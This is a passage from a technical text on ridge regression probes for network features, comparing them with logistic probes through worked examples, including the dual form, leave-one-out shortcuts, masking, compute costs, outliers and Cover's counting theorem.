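At λ = 0, the equations are $10w_1 + 2w_2 = 6$ and $2w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$. Their solution is (0.5, 0.5), which reproduces all four labels exactly. At λ = 2, the two diagonal entries become 12 and 4, and the solution is (5/11, 3/11), or about (0.455, 0.273). The scores of the first two examples fall from 1 to 0.909 and 0.727. The penalty reduces the second weight by nearly half and the first by only about a tenth.

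Hastie gives two other ways to get the same weights. The first is to minimise plain squared error over all weight vectors up to a certain length. The limit that matches a given λ depends on the data, and in the example it is 0.53 for λ = 2. The second is to add one artificial example per feature, with the value $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for that feature, zero for all others, and a target of zero. Ordinary least squares on the enlarged dataset then gives exactly the ridge weights.

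### Fewer examples than features

The matrix $X^\top X$ has one row per feature, so for the 3,840 features of Gemma-4-12B the formula requires solving 3,840 equations. A researcher with 200 labelled examples can solve 200 equations instead. Let $Y$ now stand for the targets with their means subtracted, which leaves $X^\top Y$ unchanged. The condition for the minimum says that $\lambda W = X^\top(Y - XW)$, so $W = X^\top A$ with $A = (Y - XW)/\lambda$. Substituting $X^\top A$ for $W$ in the definition of $A$ gives $(XX^\top + \lambda I)A = Y$, and therefore

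$$W = X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Y.$$

This is the dual form, which gives the same weights as the first formula. The matrix $XX^\top$ has one row per example and contains the dot product of every pair of examples.

In the dual form, each row of $A$ is one example's error divided by λ, so a weight vector is a sum of the training examples' feature vectors, each multiplied by its error over λ. The examples that the probe fits worst have the largest multipliers in absolute value. In the worked example at λ = 2, the errors are 1/11, 3/11, −3/11 and −1/11. Multiplying each feature vector by its error, adding the results and halving the sum gives (5/11, 3/11) again.

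In *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Closed-Form Solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) used the dual form to train image networks whose features let a ridge classifier learn new classes from a handful of pictures. They found that regression on one-hot targets worked well for classification, even though regression was designed for predicting quantities. The scores are not probabilities and can be negative or greater than 1, so the team had to rescale and shift them before evaluating them with cross-entropy.

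If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit every training target exactly. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the shortest of them.

### One decomposition for every penalty strength

The symmetric matrix $X^\top X$ has $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$, its eigenvectors, which are the principal components of the features. Each has an eigenvalue $\gamma_j$, equal to the sum of the squared coordinates of the examples along $v_j$. Adding $\lambda I$ leaves the directions as they are and adds λ to every eigenvalue. For one column of targets $y$, the ridge weights are therefore

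$$w_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{v_j \cdot X^\top y}{\gamma_j + \lambda}\, v_j.$$

Only the denominators depend on λ, so once a researcher has the eigenvectors, each new penalty strength takes little more than one division per direction. Rifkin and Lippert (2007), in *Notes on Regularized Least Squares*, say that searching over λ adds essentially no computation.

Compared with plain least squares, the penalty multiplies the weight vector's component along $v_j$ by $\gamma_j/(\gamma_j + \lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 where the features vary a lot and close to 0 where they vary little. In the example, the eigenvalues are 10.47 and 1.53, so λ = 2 keeps 84% of the component along the first direction and 43% of the component along the second. The sum of these factors is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

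$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_j + \lambda}.$$

At λ = 0 the probe in the example has two degrees of freedom, one per weight. At λ = 2 it has 0.84 + 0.43 = 1.27, so it is less free to fit the labels. A fitted constant adds one more degree of freedom.

The number of degrees of freedom is easier to interpret than λ itself. Multiplying all the features by 10 would make the eigenvalues 100 times larger, and λ = 2 would then leave 1.99 degrees of freedom instead of 1.27. The same λ can therefore be a strong penalty at one layer and almost no penalty at another.

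The next table follows the four-point example over a wide range of λ. The R² values are for the training examples.

| λ | Weights | Ratio of first to second | Degrees of freedom | R² | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.500) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | (0.455, 0.273) | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 4 of 4 |
| 20 | (0.195, 0.073) | 2.67 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 4 of 4 |
| 200 | (0.028, 0.010) | 2.96 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 4 of 4 |

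R² falls almost to zero while accuracy stays the same. The penalty pulls all scores towards zero, which increases the squared error, but it does not change their signs. A heavily penalised probe can therefore have a low R² even when the classes are perfectly separated.

### Leave-one-out predictions from a single fit

The most thorough form of cross-validation leaves out one example, fits the probe on the rest, predicts the held-out label, and repeats this for each of the $n$ examples. This takes $n$ separate fits for most predictors but only one for a ridge probe.

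The fitted scores are linear in the targets, $\hat y = Hy$, with

$$H = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it maps the targets $y$ to the fitted scores $\hat{y}$. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$, the amount by which the example's fitted score changes when its own target changes by one. The leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom.

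Hastie presents a short argument for the shortcut, which he attributes to Golub and colleagues. Leave out example $i$, refit, and let $p_i$ be the prediction for it. Now put the example back, but with the target $p_i$ in place of $y_i$. The refitted weights are still the best ones, because the returned example has zero error under them and no other weights could do better on it. A fit on all the data with this altered target must therefore give example $i$ the score $p_i$. But altering the target from $y_i$ to $p_i$ changes the original score $\hat y_i$ by $H_{ii}(p_i - y_i)$. So $p_i = \hat y_i + H_{ii}(p_i - y_i)$, and rearranging gives

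$$y_i - p_i = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - H_{ii}}.$$

The leave-one-out error is the ordinary error divided by one minus the leverage. For the four points at λ = 2:

| Features | Label | Fitted score | Leverage | Leave-one-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +1 | 0.909 | 0.364 | 0.857 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.625 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.727 | 0.273 | −0.625 |
| (−2, 0) | −1 | −0.909 | 0.364 | −0.857 |

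Refitting by hand without the first point gives the weights (0.429, 0.286), which predict 2 × 0.429 = 0.857 for that point, the same value as the shortcut. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the same identity using a formula for updating a matrix inverse, which also gives the new weights directly. The paper notes that the identity holds exactly for any set of features.

Fitting a constant changes the result, because leaving out an example also changes the means. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) corrects for this when the features are centred by dividing by $1 - H_{ii} - 1/n$. With a constant, the predictions for the first two points would be 0.765 and 0.429. The difference is large here because $n$ is 4, and it would be negligible with thousands of examples. The correction does not cover rescaling the features to unit variance. If the variances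 are computed from all the examples, each leave-one-out prediction still depends slightly on the example left out.

Leverage depends on the features and λ, but not on the labels. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) notes that the same leverages can therefore be used for every class at a given λ. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, uses the same fact to test classifiers against shuffled labels. $H$ stays the same, so each shuffle only requires multiplying it by a new $y$.

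Leaving out one example at a time is too lenient when examples come in groups. In the recordings that Rahul and colleagues used, a missing 40-millisecond slice would still have near-identical neighbours in the training data. Treder describes a version of the shortcut for leaving out a whole group $T$, such as all the slices from one speaker:

$$y_T - p_T = (I - H_T)^{-1}(y_T - \hat y_T),$$

where $H_T$ contains the rows and columns of $H$ that belong to the group. For the four points at λ = 2, leaving out both positive examples together lowers their predictions to 0.8 and 0.6.

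### Discriminant analysis and the difference of means

With two classes, the ridge probe is closely related to linear discriminant analysis, which maximises the Fisher ratio. Let $\Delta = \bar h_1 - \bar h_2$ be the difference between the class means, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the class sizes. For labels of +1 and −1, and centred features,

$$X^\top y = \frac{2n_1n_2}{n}\,\Delta, \qquad X^\top X = n(S_w + S_b), \qquad S_b = \frac{n_1n_2}{n^2}\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

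Whatever $w$ is, $S_b w$ is a multiple of Δ. It can therefore move to the right-hand side of the ridge equations, where it changes the length of the solution but not its direction:

$$w \;\propto\; \Big(S_w + \frac{\lambda}{n}I\Big)^{-1}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_2).$$

At λ = 0, $w$ points along $S_w^{-1}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_2)$, the direction of linear discriminant analysis. Treder proves this and the ridge version, and shows that the numbers used to code the two classes do not affect the direction. When λ is very large, the identity matrix dominates and $w$ points along the difference of the class means.

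In the four-point example, the class means are (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Their difference is (3, 1), so the ratio of the weights in the table rises towards 3 as λ grows. All the variation within each class runs along (1, −1), so $S_w$ has no inverse. As λ shrinks to zero, the direction tends to (1, 1), where the Fisher ratio is infinite because the examples of each class project to the same point. The ratio is 81 along the direction for λ = 2 and 25 along the difference of means.

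Difference-of-means classifiers have fewer quantities to estimate, but they ignore correlations between features, which is a weakness when those correlations help to separate the classes. In *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) studied a classifier that uses only class averages and class frequencies, and observed that it makes the same predictions as ridge regression with an infinite penalty. For two equally common classes that form round Gaussian clouds of the same size, no classifier does better than this one. If the classes differ in frequency, the equivalence holds only when the penalty also applies to the constant terms. Ridge regression usually leaves these unpenalized, so as the penalty grows, the weights shrink toward zero while the constants stay at the class frequencies, and the probe predicts the most common class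 for every input.

The ridge probe's threshold can differ from the one in discriminant analysis even at moderate λ. Treder's version of discriminant analysis places the boundary halfway between the projected class means, while the constant in least squares also depends on the class sizes. The two thresholds agree when the classes are the same size. Otherwise, a ridge probe can have poor accuracy even if its direction is good, and Treder recommends correcting the constant, balancing the classes, or using a score that does not depend on the threshold.

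The connection also ties R² to class spread. At λ = 0, the two-class R² on the training examples is

$$R^2 = \frac{F}{1 + F},$$

where $F$ is the largest Fisher ratio over all directions. This follows because R² is then the between-class share of the total variance of the scores. The earlier example of a single feature with a Fisher ratio of 4 therefore has an R² of 0.8. In the XOR problem, both are zero. For two classes, then, an unpenalised ridge probe scored by R² measures class spread along the best available direction. It does not measure the spread in other directions, which can change a great deal without affecting it.

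### Three classes in a row

The equivalence breaks down with more than two classes. Suppose there is one feature and there are six examples: class A at −5 and −3, class B at −1 and 1, and class C at 3 and 5. Two cuts, at −2 and 2, separate the classes perfectly. The feature averages zero, each class makes up a third of the examples, and the sum of the squared feature values is 70. The ridge formula gives the scores

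$$s_A = \frac13 - \frac{8x}{70+\lambda}, \qquad s_B = \frac13, \qquad s_C = \frac13 + \frac{8x}{70+\lambda}.$$

The score of class B is flat because its examples lie symmetrically around the overall mean. Class A has a higher score than class B for any negative $x$, and class C does for any positive $x$. The probe therefore never predicts class B, an effect statisticians call masking, and its accuracy is 67% at every λ.

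Linear scores can separate these classes. With $s_A = -2x - 4$, $s_B = 0$ and $s_C = 2x - 4$, class B has the highest score between −2 and 2, and all six predictions are right. A logistic probe can reach this solution, because cross-entropy falls as the scores of the wrong classes drop further below the score of the right one. But these scores have a large squared error. At $x = -5$, class C scores −14 where the target is 0, which gives a squared error of 196. As in the XOR problem, the linear predictor that exactly minimizes the squared-error loss is not the most accurate one.

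These six points therefore contradict Batra and colleagues' claim that the ridge probe measures accessibility independently of any loss. A logistic probe can classify all six correctly from these features, while a ridge probe on the same features gets a third of them wrong. In lecture notes on applied statistics, Breheny concludes from a similar case that linear regression is not a very good classifier, and that partial or complete masking can easily occur when there are many classes.

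Multi-class discriminant analysis repairs the problem by adding a constant that depends on where each class lies. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, derive its scores by modelling each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

$$\delta_k(h) = \bar h_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\,\bar h_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar h_k + \ln \pi_k,$$

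where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$. In the example, the class means are −4, 0 and 4, and the variance within each class is 1. Leaving out the equal frequencies, the scores are $-4x - 8$, 0 and $4x - 8$. The −8 lowers the outer classes near the centre, so class B wins between −2 and 2. If the within-class covariance is the identity matrix and the classes are equally common, the rule is simply to pick the nearest class mean.

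The regression still retains the information, because the fitted scores change steadily with $x$. The error comes from picking the highest score. If we average each of the three fitted scores over the examples of each class, and assign every example to the class whose averages are closest to its own scores, all six predictions are correct. Comparing the fitted scores with the one-hot targets would not help, since the nearest target always belongs to the class with the highest score.

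This is close to how statisticians turn least squares into full discriminant analysis. Hastie, Buja and Tibshirani (1995), in *Penalized Discriminant Analysis*, use optimal scoring, which fits numerical values for the classes together with the regression weights. In the example, the best values are proportional to −1, 0 and 1. A single regression on them has an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the one-hot columns of A and C and 0 for that of B. For $C$ classes, Treder describes running the ordinary regression on one-hot targets and then finding the eigenvectors of the small $C \times C$ matrix $\hat Y^\top Y$, which combine the columns of weights into at most $C - 1$ discriminant directions. The classifier rescales these directions and picks the nearest class mean. Adding a ridge penalty to the regression gives discriminant analysis with a penalised within-class scatter, so a researcher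 can keep the closed form and avoid masking with little extra effort.

The effect of masking on a probe depends on the layer and the labels. If no class mean is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one, which requires at least $C - 1$ feature dimensions, a linear score can equal 1 at the mean of one class and 0 at the means of all the others. Masking is then not a problem for tight classes at λ = 0. This condition fails at the early layers of some networks. ResNet-50, for example, has far fewer averaged features than classes after its first block, but more features than classes after its last. A ridge probe could therefore lose accuracy to masking at the first block but not at the last, which would exaggerate the improvement with depth. Masking can also affect ordered labels, such as levels of difficulty, if a network represents them along a single direction.

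A strong penalty can bring masking back even when the features have enough dimensions to avoid it. If the six examples are given a second feature, equal to 1 for class B and −0.5 for the other two classes, the ridge probe classifies all six correctly at λ = 0, because the second feature singles out class B. But the examples vary much less along this feature than along the first, so the penalty shrinks its weights faster. Once λ exceeds 37.2, the probe assigns both examples of class B to the outer classes, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 67% even though the features have not changed.

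## Reasons to prefer a closed-form predictor to gradient training

A ridge probe can misclassify a third of the examples on features that a logistic probe separates perfectly, as in the example of three classes in a row. Researchers use it anyway because its formula gives one exact answer, usually quickly, with no training settings to tune. A carefully fitted logistic probe shares some of these advantages, and the others depend on how many probes the researcher has to fit.

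### One answer for each penalty strength

Solving the ridge equations for the same features, labels and λ gives the same weights, apart from rounding. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this solution does not depend on the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of training steps. With gradient descent, those settings can interfere with a comparison between layers. Rahul and colleagues used the same settings throughout Gemma-4-12B, but this can bring a probe very close to its minimum loss at one layer and leave it well short at another.

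The logistic loss is convex, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, so avoiding poor local minima is not a reason to prefer the closed-form predictor for linear probes. With any penalty above zero, the loss also has exactly one minimum. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019) note in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* that linear SVMs also have a unique solution, which does not depend on the starting point or the optimiser's path.

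When a flat boundary separates the training examples, the loss of a logistic probe without a penalty never reaches a minimum, because scaling up the weights of a separating predictor always lowers the cross-entropy. Mai and Liao (2020) point out in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* that the solution is then undefined. This usually happens when there are more features than examples, and the weights then depend on when the researcher stops training. Adding even a small penalty gives the loss a minimum.

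A penalised logistic probe doesn't need gradient descent either. Bertinetto and colleagues fit logistic regression with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to get close to the minimum in a few steps. Suppose the objective is the summed cross-entropy plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, the labels $y_i$ are 0 or 1, and $p_i$ is the current predicted probability of a 1. Leaving out the constant, each step computes

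$$w_{\text{new}} = (X^\top S X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top S z, \qquad z_i = w\cdot x_i + \frac{y_i - p_i}{s_i},$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $s_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. This is a ridge regression in which each example has its own weight. If the probe starts from zero, every $p_i$ is 1/2, every $s_i$ is 1/4, and every $z_i$ is 2 or −2. The first step therefore gives

$$w = 2\,(X^\top X + 4\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y_{\pm},$$

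where $y_\pm$ holds the labels recoded as +1 and −1. This is twice the weight vector of a ridge probe with penalty 4λ, so the two make identical predictions. With two classes, a ridge probe is in effect a logistic probe after one Newton step. Later steps reduce the weight of examples that the probe already classifies confidently. The choice between the two probes is therefore mostly a choice between two losses, and only secondarily one between a formula and a training loop.

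The uniqueness argument is much stronger for nonlinear probes. A small neural network can reach different solutions from different starting weights, which is one reason to train many and keep the best, as Pimentel and colleagues did. Kernel ridge regression replaces the dot products in the dual form with a nonlinear measure of similarity and still has an exact solution. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (Mercier and Santin, 2026) uses a local version to probe frozen features. For each new input, this version finds the nearest training examples and solves a small set of equations for those alone, so there is nothing to train in advance. The computation happens at prediction time instead, and grows with the cube of the number of neighbours.

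### Where gradient descent ends up

Peng and colleagues also derive the ridge formula as the end point of gradient descent. Write $H = X^\top X + \lambda I$. The gradient of half the ridge objective is $HW - X^\top Y$, so a step of size η changes the weights to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,(HW_t - X^\top Y).$$

The exact solution $W^*$ satisfies $HW^* = X^\top Y$. Subtracting it from both sides gives

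$$W_{t+1} - W^* = (I - \eta H)(W_t - W^*).$$

Each step multiplies the remaining error along the direction $v_j$ by $1 - \eta(\gamma_j + \lambda)$, where $\gamma_j$ is the eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ for that direction. The error dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1 for every direction, which requires η to be positive and smaller than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Starting from zero, the weights after $t$ steps are

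$$W_t = \big(I - (I - \eta H)^t\big)\,W^*,$$

and they approach the formula's answer as $t$ grows.

The same expression shows why stopping early acts like an extra penalty. Without a penalty, $t$ gradient steps recover a fraction $1 - (1-\eta\gamma_j)^t$ of the least-squares weight along $v_j$, while a ridge penalty keeps $\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+\lambda)$ of it. Both fractions are smallest in the directions where the features vary least. When $\gamma_j$ is very small, they are roughly $t\eta\gamma_j$ and $\gamma_j/\lambda$, which are equal if $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. The table compares the two fractions on the four-point example from the previous section, whose eigenvalues are 10.47 and 1.53, with η = 0.05.

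| Steps | Recovered by gradient descent (first, second direction) | Matching λ | Kept by ridge (first, second direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77%, 15% | 10 | 51%, 13% |
| 10 | 100%, 55% | 2 | 84%, 43% |
| 40 | 100%, 96% | 0.5 | 95%, 75% |

The match is only rough, but in both cases the second direction lags behind the first. The lag can be far longer in a real network, where some directions vary much less than others. If a direction's eigenvalue is a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, and η is 1 divided by the largest, plain gradient descent recovers only 9.5% of the weight along that direction after 1,000 steps, the number Rahul and colleagues used. It needs about 30,000 steps to recover 95%. If one layer carries class information along such directions and another does not, a probe that hasn't converged will underestimate how discriminative the first layer is. Giving every feature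 the same variance doesn't prevent this, because correlated features still produce very unequal eigenvalues.

Stopping a fit before it converges can improve accuracy on new examples, for the same reason that a penalty can. Lee and colleagues ran their SVM solver for only three iterations and got slightly higher accuracy than at convergence. The ridge probe has the advantage that its penalty is a single number, which a researcher can choose with validation data and report. When gradient descent stops early, the effective penalty depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the eigenvalues of each layer.

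The derivation applies only to gradient descent on squared error. Gradient descent on cross-entropy produces different weights, so the ridge formula does not give the logistic probe's solution.

### What the computation costs

Suppose a researcher wants to fit a probe for one binary label to 10,000 examples with 4,096 features each. Each operation counted below is a multiplication followed by an addition.

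| Operation | Count |
|---|---|
| Form $X^\top X$ | $nd^2 \approx 1.7\times10^{11}$ |
| Solve the equations | about $d^3 \approx 6.9\times10^{10}$ |
| Fit one more label at the same λ | $nd + d^2 \approx 5.8\times10^{7}$ |
| Take one gradient descent step for one label | $2nd \approx 8.2\times10^{7}$ |

A solver that uses the symmetry of the matrix needs fewer operations for the first two rows. In 32-bit numbers, $X^\top X$ takes up 67 MB and the features 164 MB. A processor that performs a trillion of these operations per second would finish the first fit in about a quarter of a second.

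For a single label, the closed-form solution can take more arithmetic than gradient descent. The first two rows add up to about 2,900 gradient steps, so a training run of 1,000 steps needs about a third as many operations. With enough labels, the closed-form solution takes less arithmetic, because neither $X^\top X$ nor its factorisation depends on the labels. Each additional label takes about a four-thousandth as many operations as the first, which is fewer than a single gradient step. $X^\top X$ can also be reused for each new λ. The closed-form solution therefore saves a lot of computation when scoring a layer on fifty labels at ten penalty strengths.

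Newton's method for the logistic probe does not allow this reuse. The example weights change at every step and differ between labels, so each step has to form a new matrix and solve a new linear system. With ten classes, each step solves for 40,960 probe weights at once, and a cubic solve takes about 1,000 times as many operations as the ridge solve. Researchers therefore usually fit large logistic probes with gradient-only methods.

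The closed-form solution also requires only one pass over the data, because a researcher can build up $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ batch by batch. This matters when the features do not fit in memory. At Alain and Bengio's speed of 6,000 saved examples per second, one pass over 1.3 million ImageNet photographs takes about 3.6 minutes, while 100 passes of gradient descent take six hours.

For smaller datasets, extracting the features can take much longer than fitting either probe. Alain and Bengio's network processed 100 images per second, so 10,000 images would take 100 seconds, and saving a fraction of a second on the fit would hardly matter. That was on 2016 hardware, but Mercier and Santin make the same point about current systems, arguing that a fair benchmark should weigh the computation needed for the solve against that needed for the features.

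Lee and colleagues timed the network and classifier together on classification tasks with five classes and one example picture per class. With a small four-layer network, each task took 6 milliseconds with a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, 20 with ridge regression and 28 with an SVM. With a 12-layer network, the times were 60, 68 and 78 milliseconds. The larger network took up most of that time, so the choice of classifier made relatively little difference. They used a general-purpose solver for ridge regression as well as for the SVM, so the closed-form formula might have been faster.

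Very wide layers are a more serious obstacle. With a million features, $X^\top X$ would take up 4 TB, so the researcher would have to use the dual form or keep only a subset of the features.

### Differentiating through the solution

The ridge weights are a smooth function of the features, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in any feature would change the fitted probe and therefore its loss on other examples. The only unusual step is differentiating the inverse of the matrix $A$ in the ridge solution, $d(A^{-1}) = -A^{-1}(dA)A^{-1}$. The researcher can use the resulting gradients to train a network, or even to optimize its input images, so that a ridge probe fitted to the features performs well.

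Bertinetto and colleagues used the closed-form ridge solution to train their image networks. For each small task, the system fits a ridge classifier to a few pictures, computes its cross-entropy on other pictures of the same classes, and passes the gradient back through the solution to the network's weights. It learns λ in the same way. Other researchers had passed gradients back through the steps of gradient descent, which uses a lot of memory and so limits the number of steps.

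Differentiating through a probe does not require a closed form. Lee and colleagues differentiated through SVMs, which have no closed-form solution, by using the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. These conditions give the solution's derivative without a record of the solver's steps. The same approach works for a penalised logistic probe.

Peng and colleagues apply the idea to dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples. They start with one random image per class. In each of 4,000 steps, they compute the images' features with a frozen network, fit a ridge probe to them, measure the probe's cross-entropy on real photographs, and change the pixels to reduce this loss. They then train an ordinary linear classifier on the synthetic images by gradient descent. With features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network, this classifier reached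 89.2% accuracy on real photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 95.1% for one trained on all the real images.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the closed form. The main rival method adjusts the synthetic images until they produce the same probe gradients as real ones. On the full 1,000 classes, it reached 75.0% with heavy image augmentation and 63.2% without, while the closed-form method reached 75.6%. The closed-form method took 46 seconds per 100 iterations, compared with 642 for the rival with heavy augmentation and 42 without. The large speed-up therefore comes from leaving out the heavy augmentation. The closed-form solver may make that possible, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate its effect from the effects of the loss and their lighter augmentation.

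These uses are a good reason to choose ridge when the probe is part of a training process, but they have little bearing on whether to measure a frozen layer with a ridge probe, since scoring the layer requires no derivatives.

### Squared error in place of cross-entropy

Squared error can be the better loss for classification, even though it penalises a score of 3 for the correct class as heavily as a score of −1. Mai and Liao compared it with all other smooth convex losses of the example's margin (its score multiplied by its label of +1 or −1), including the logistic loss. They studied two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix $C$, when the numbers of examples and features are both large.

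Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, every loss in this family gives weights that point in the ideal direction, $C^{-1}\mu$, on average. The losses differ only in how much the weights vary around it from one training sample to another. Let $c_i$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ falls as its margin rises, which can be thought of as the example's pull on the weights. For large samples, the error on new examples approaches

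$$Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + V}}\right), \qquad \Delta^2 = \mu^\top C^{-1}\mu, \qquad V = \frac{d\sum_i c_i^2}{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The error is lowest when $V$ is smallest, and $V$ is smaller the more equal the pulls are. At the minimum of any unpenalised loss, the pulls must balance each other out, and Mai and Liao prove that least squares does this with the most equal pulls possible. The logistic loss gives little pull to examples that the probe already classifies confidently, so it effectively learns from fewer of them.

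The result also holds with a ridge penalty, as long as each loss uses its own best λ, and Mai and Liao extend it to some non-Gaussian mixtures. The result does not cover three or more classes, so it does not rule out masking. They also mention work on data without this two-cloud structure, where squared error was not generally optimal but came close when the labels followed a logistic model.

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, consider any number of Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In the limit of unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis then gives the same classifier as minimising cross-entropy. To illustrate this, they trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits with cross-entropy and displayed its weights as pictures next to those from the discriminant analysis formula. The two sets of weights look almost identical,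 but Dine and Furon do not compare the classifiers' accuracies in this example. They suggest that the equivalence explains why linear probes work so well on strong pretrained networks, whose features may be roughly Gaussian within each class.

This supports using a closed-form predictor, but with three or more classes the predictor should be penalised discriminant analysis, because the plain ridge probe is prone to masking.

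Evidence from trained networks shows only small differences between losses. Lee and colleagues trained their 12-layer network once with a ridge classifier and once with an SVM, then tested both versions on tasks with five new classes.

| Image collection | Ridge, 1 picture per class | SVM, 1 picture | Ridge, 5 pictures | SVM, 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 61.4% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
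| tieredImageNet | 65.4% | 66.0% | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.6% | 72.0% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| FC100 | 40.5% | 41.1% | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The SVM was ahead in six of the eight comparisons, but only the first difference exceeds the reported margins of error. With the four-layer network, ridge was ahead in three of four comparisons. Each network also learned features to suit its own classifier, so these results compare whole systems and do not show how two probes would differ on the same frozen features. In addition, an SVM is not a logistic probe.

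Peng and colleagues found a larger effect when they kept the ridge fit the same and changed the loss that guides the synthetic images. Switching that loss from squared error to cross-entropy raised accuracy on 100 classes from 82.1% to 85.0%, averaged over four pretrained networks. When they made the images for DINOv2 and tested them on the other three networks, the switch raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 50.9%. Squared error worked well for fitting the ridge predictor but was a poor criterion for judging the fit. Accuracy is likewise a better score to report than squared error on one-hot targets when a ridge probe predicts classes.

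### Outliers

Least squares is also sensitive to examples that lie far from the boundary on the correct side. For example, a ridge probe trained on one feature, with negative examples at −3, −2 and −1 and positive examples at 1, 2 and 3, puts the boundary at 0 and gets all six right. If the last example moves from 3 to 30, a boundary at 0 would still be perfect. But with two classes of equal size and a single feature, the ridge boundary is always at the overall mean, which is now 4.5. The probe therefore misclassifies the examples at 1 and 2, and its accuracy falls to 67% at every λ. With the boundary at 0 and a weight of 1, the distant example would score 30 against a target of 1. Least squares reduces that error by moving the boundary, even though this makes two predictions wrong. A logistic probe with a small penalty keeps the boundary near 0 because the distant example has almost no effect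 on it. Logistic regression's unequal weighting of examples wastes data in Mai and Liao's Gaussian clouds, but it is an advantage here.

Real features can contain such examples, like the unusually long vectors in Yu and Park's image networks. Ayeni (2018), in *Making ordinary least squares linear classifiers more robust*, proposes appending a 1 to each feature vector for the constant, dividing the result by its length, and then fitting least squares. A distant example can then no longer dominate the fit. The boundary in the original features is still flat, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of a score. In the example with the outlier at 30, this moves the boundary from 4.5 to about −0.01, and all six predictions are correct. The method keeps the closed form, but it also changes the fit when there are no outliers.

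### When to use each probe

Ridge is the natural choice for numerical labels such as pitch, because R² is based on squared error. It also works well for two classes of similar size without extreme feature vectors, and Mai and Liao's result suggests that it may be more accurate than a logistic probe when examples are scarce. Its speed matters most when a researcher scores many layers on many labels.

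A logistic probe is better when a few feature vectors are much longer than the rest, or when many classes and few features make masking likely. It is also better when the result has to be in bits, because ridge scores need rescaling first. Suppose a ridge probe fits its targets perfectly, with a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for 99 others. Applying the softmax function directly to these scores, as a logistic probe does to its own, would give the correct class a probability of only 2.7%. Anyone using a logistic probe should include a penalty and check that the gradient is close to zero before comparing layers.

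If a conclusion depends on a small difference between two layers, it is worth fitting both probes to each layer, because the choice of loss can change the ranking. This happened for layers 5 and 7 on Caltech-101 when Zeiler and Fergus replaced their SVM with a softmax classifier.

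## How dimension, sample size and penalty strength move the score

A ridge probe minimises its objective exactly, but only over the training examples. It can differ greatly from the layer's best linear predictor over all inputs when the layer has thousands of features and the researcher has only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, as is common with language models. The gap depends on the layer's width, the number of examples, the penalty and how the features vary. Two layers can therefore get different scores even if their best linear predictors do equally well.

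### Counting the labellings that a probe can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. With two classes, $n$ points have $2^n$ possible labellings. Suppose the points have $d$ features and are in general position, which means that every subset of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is then

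$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the proof, which adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first $n$ points. If one of its boundaries can pass through the new point, tilting that boundary slightly can give the point either label. Otherwise, only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ of the old labellings extend in two ways and the rest in one. This gives $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, and applying it repeatedly gives the formula.

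When $n \le d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so all $2^n$ labellings are separable. When $n = 2d$, it includes half of a symmetric row of coefficients, so exactly half of all labellings are separable.

A probe also has a constant, which works like an extra feature that always equals 1, so the sum runs up to $k = d$. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this count as an upper limit for any set of points. For the four points of the XOR problem, the count is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two that a linear probe cannot produce are XOR itself and XOR with the classes swapped.

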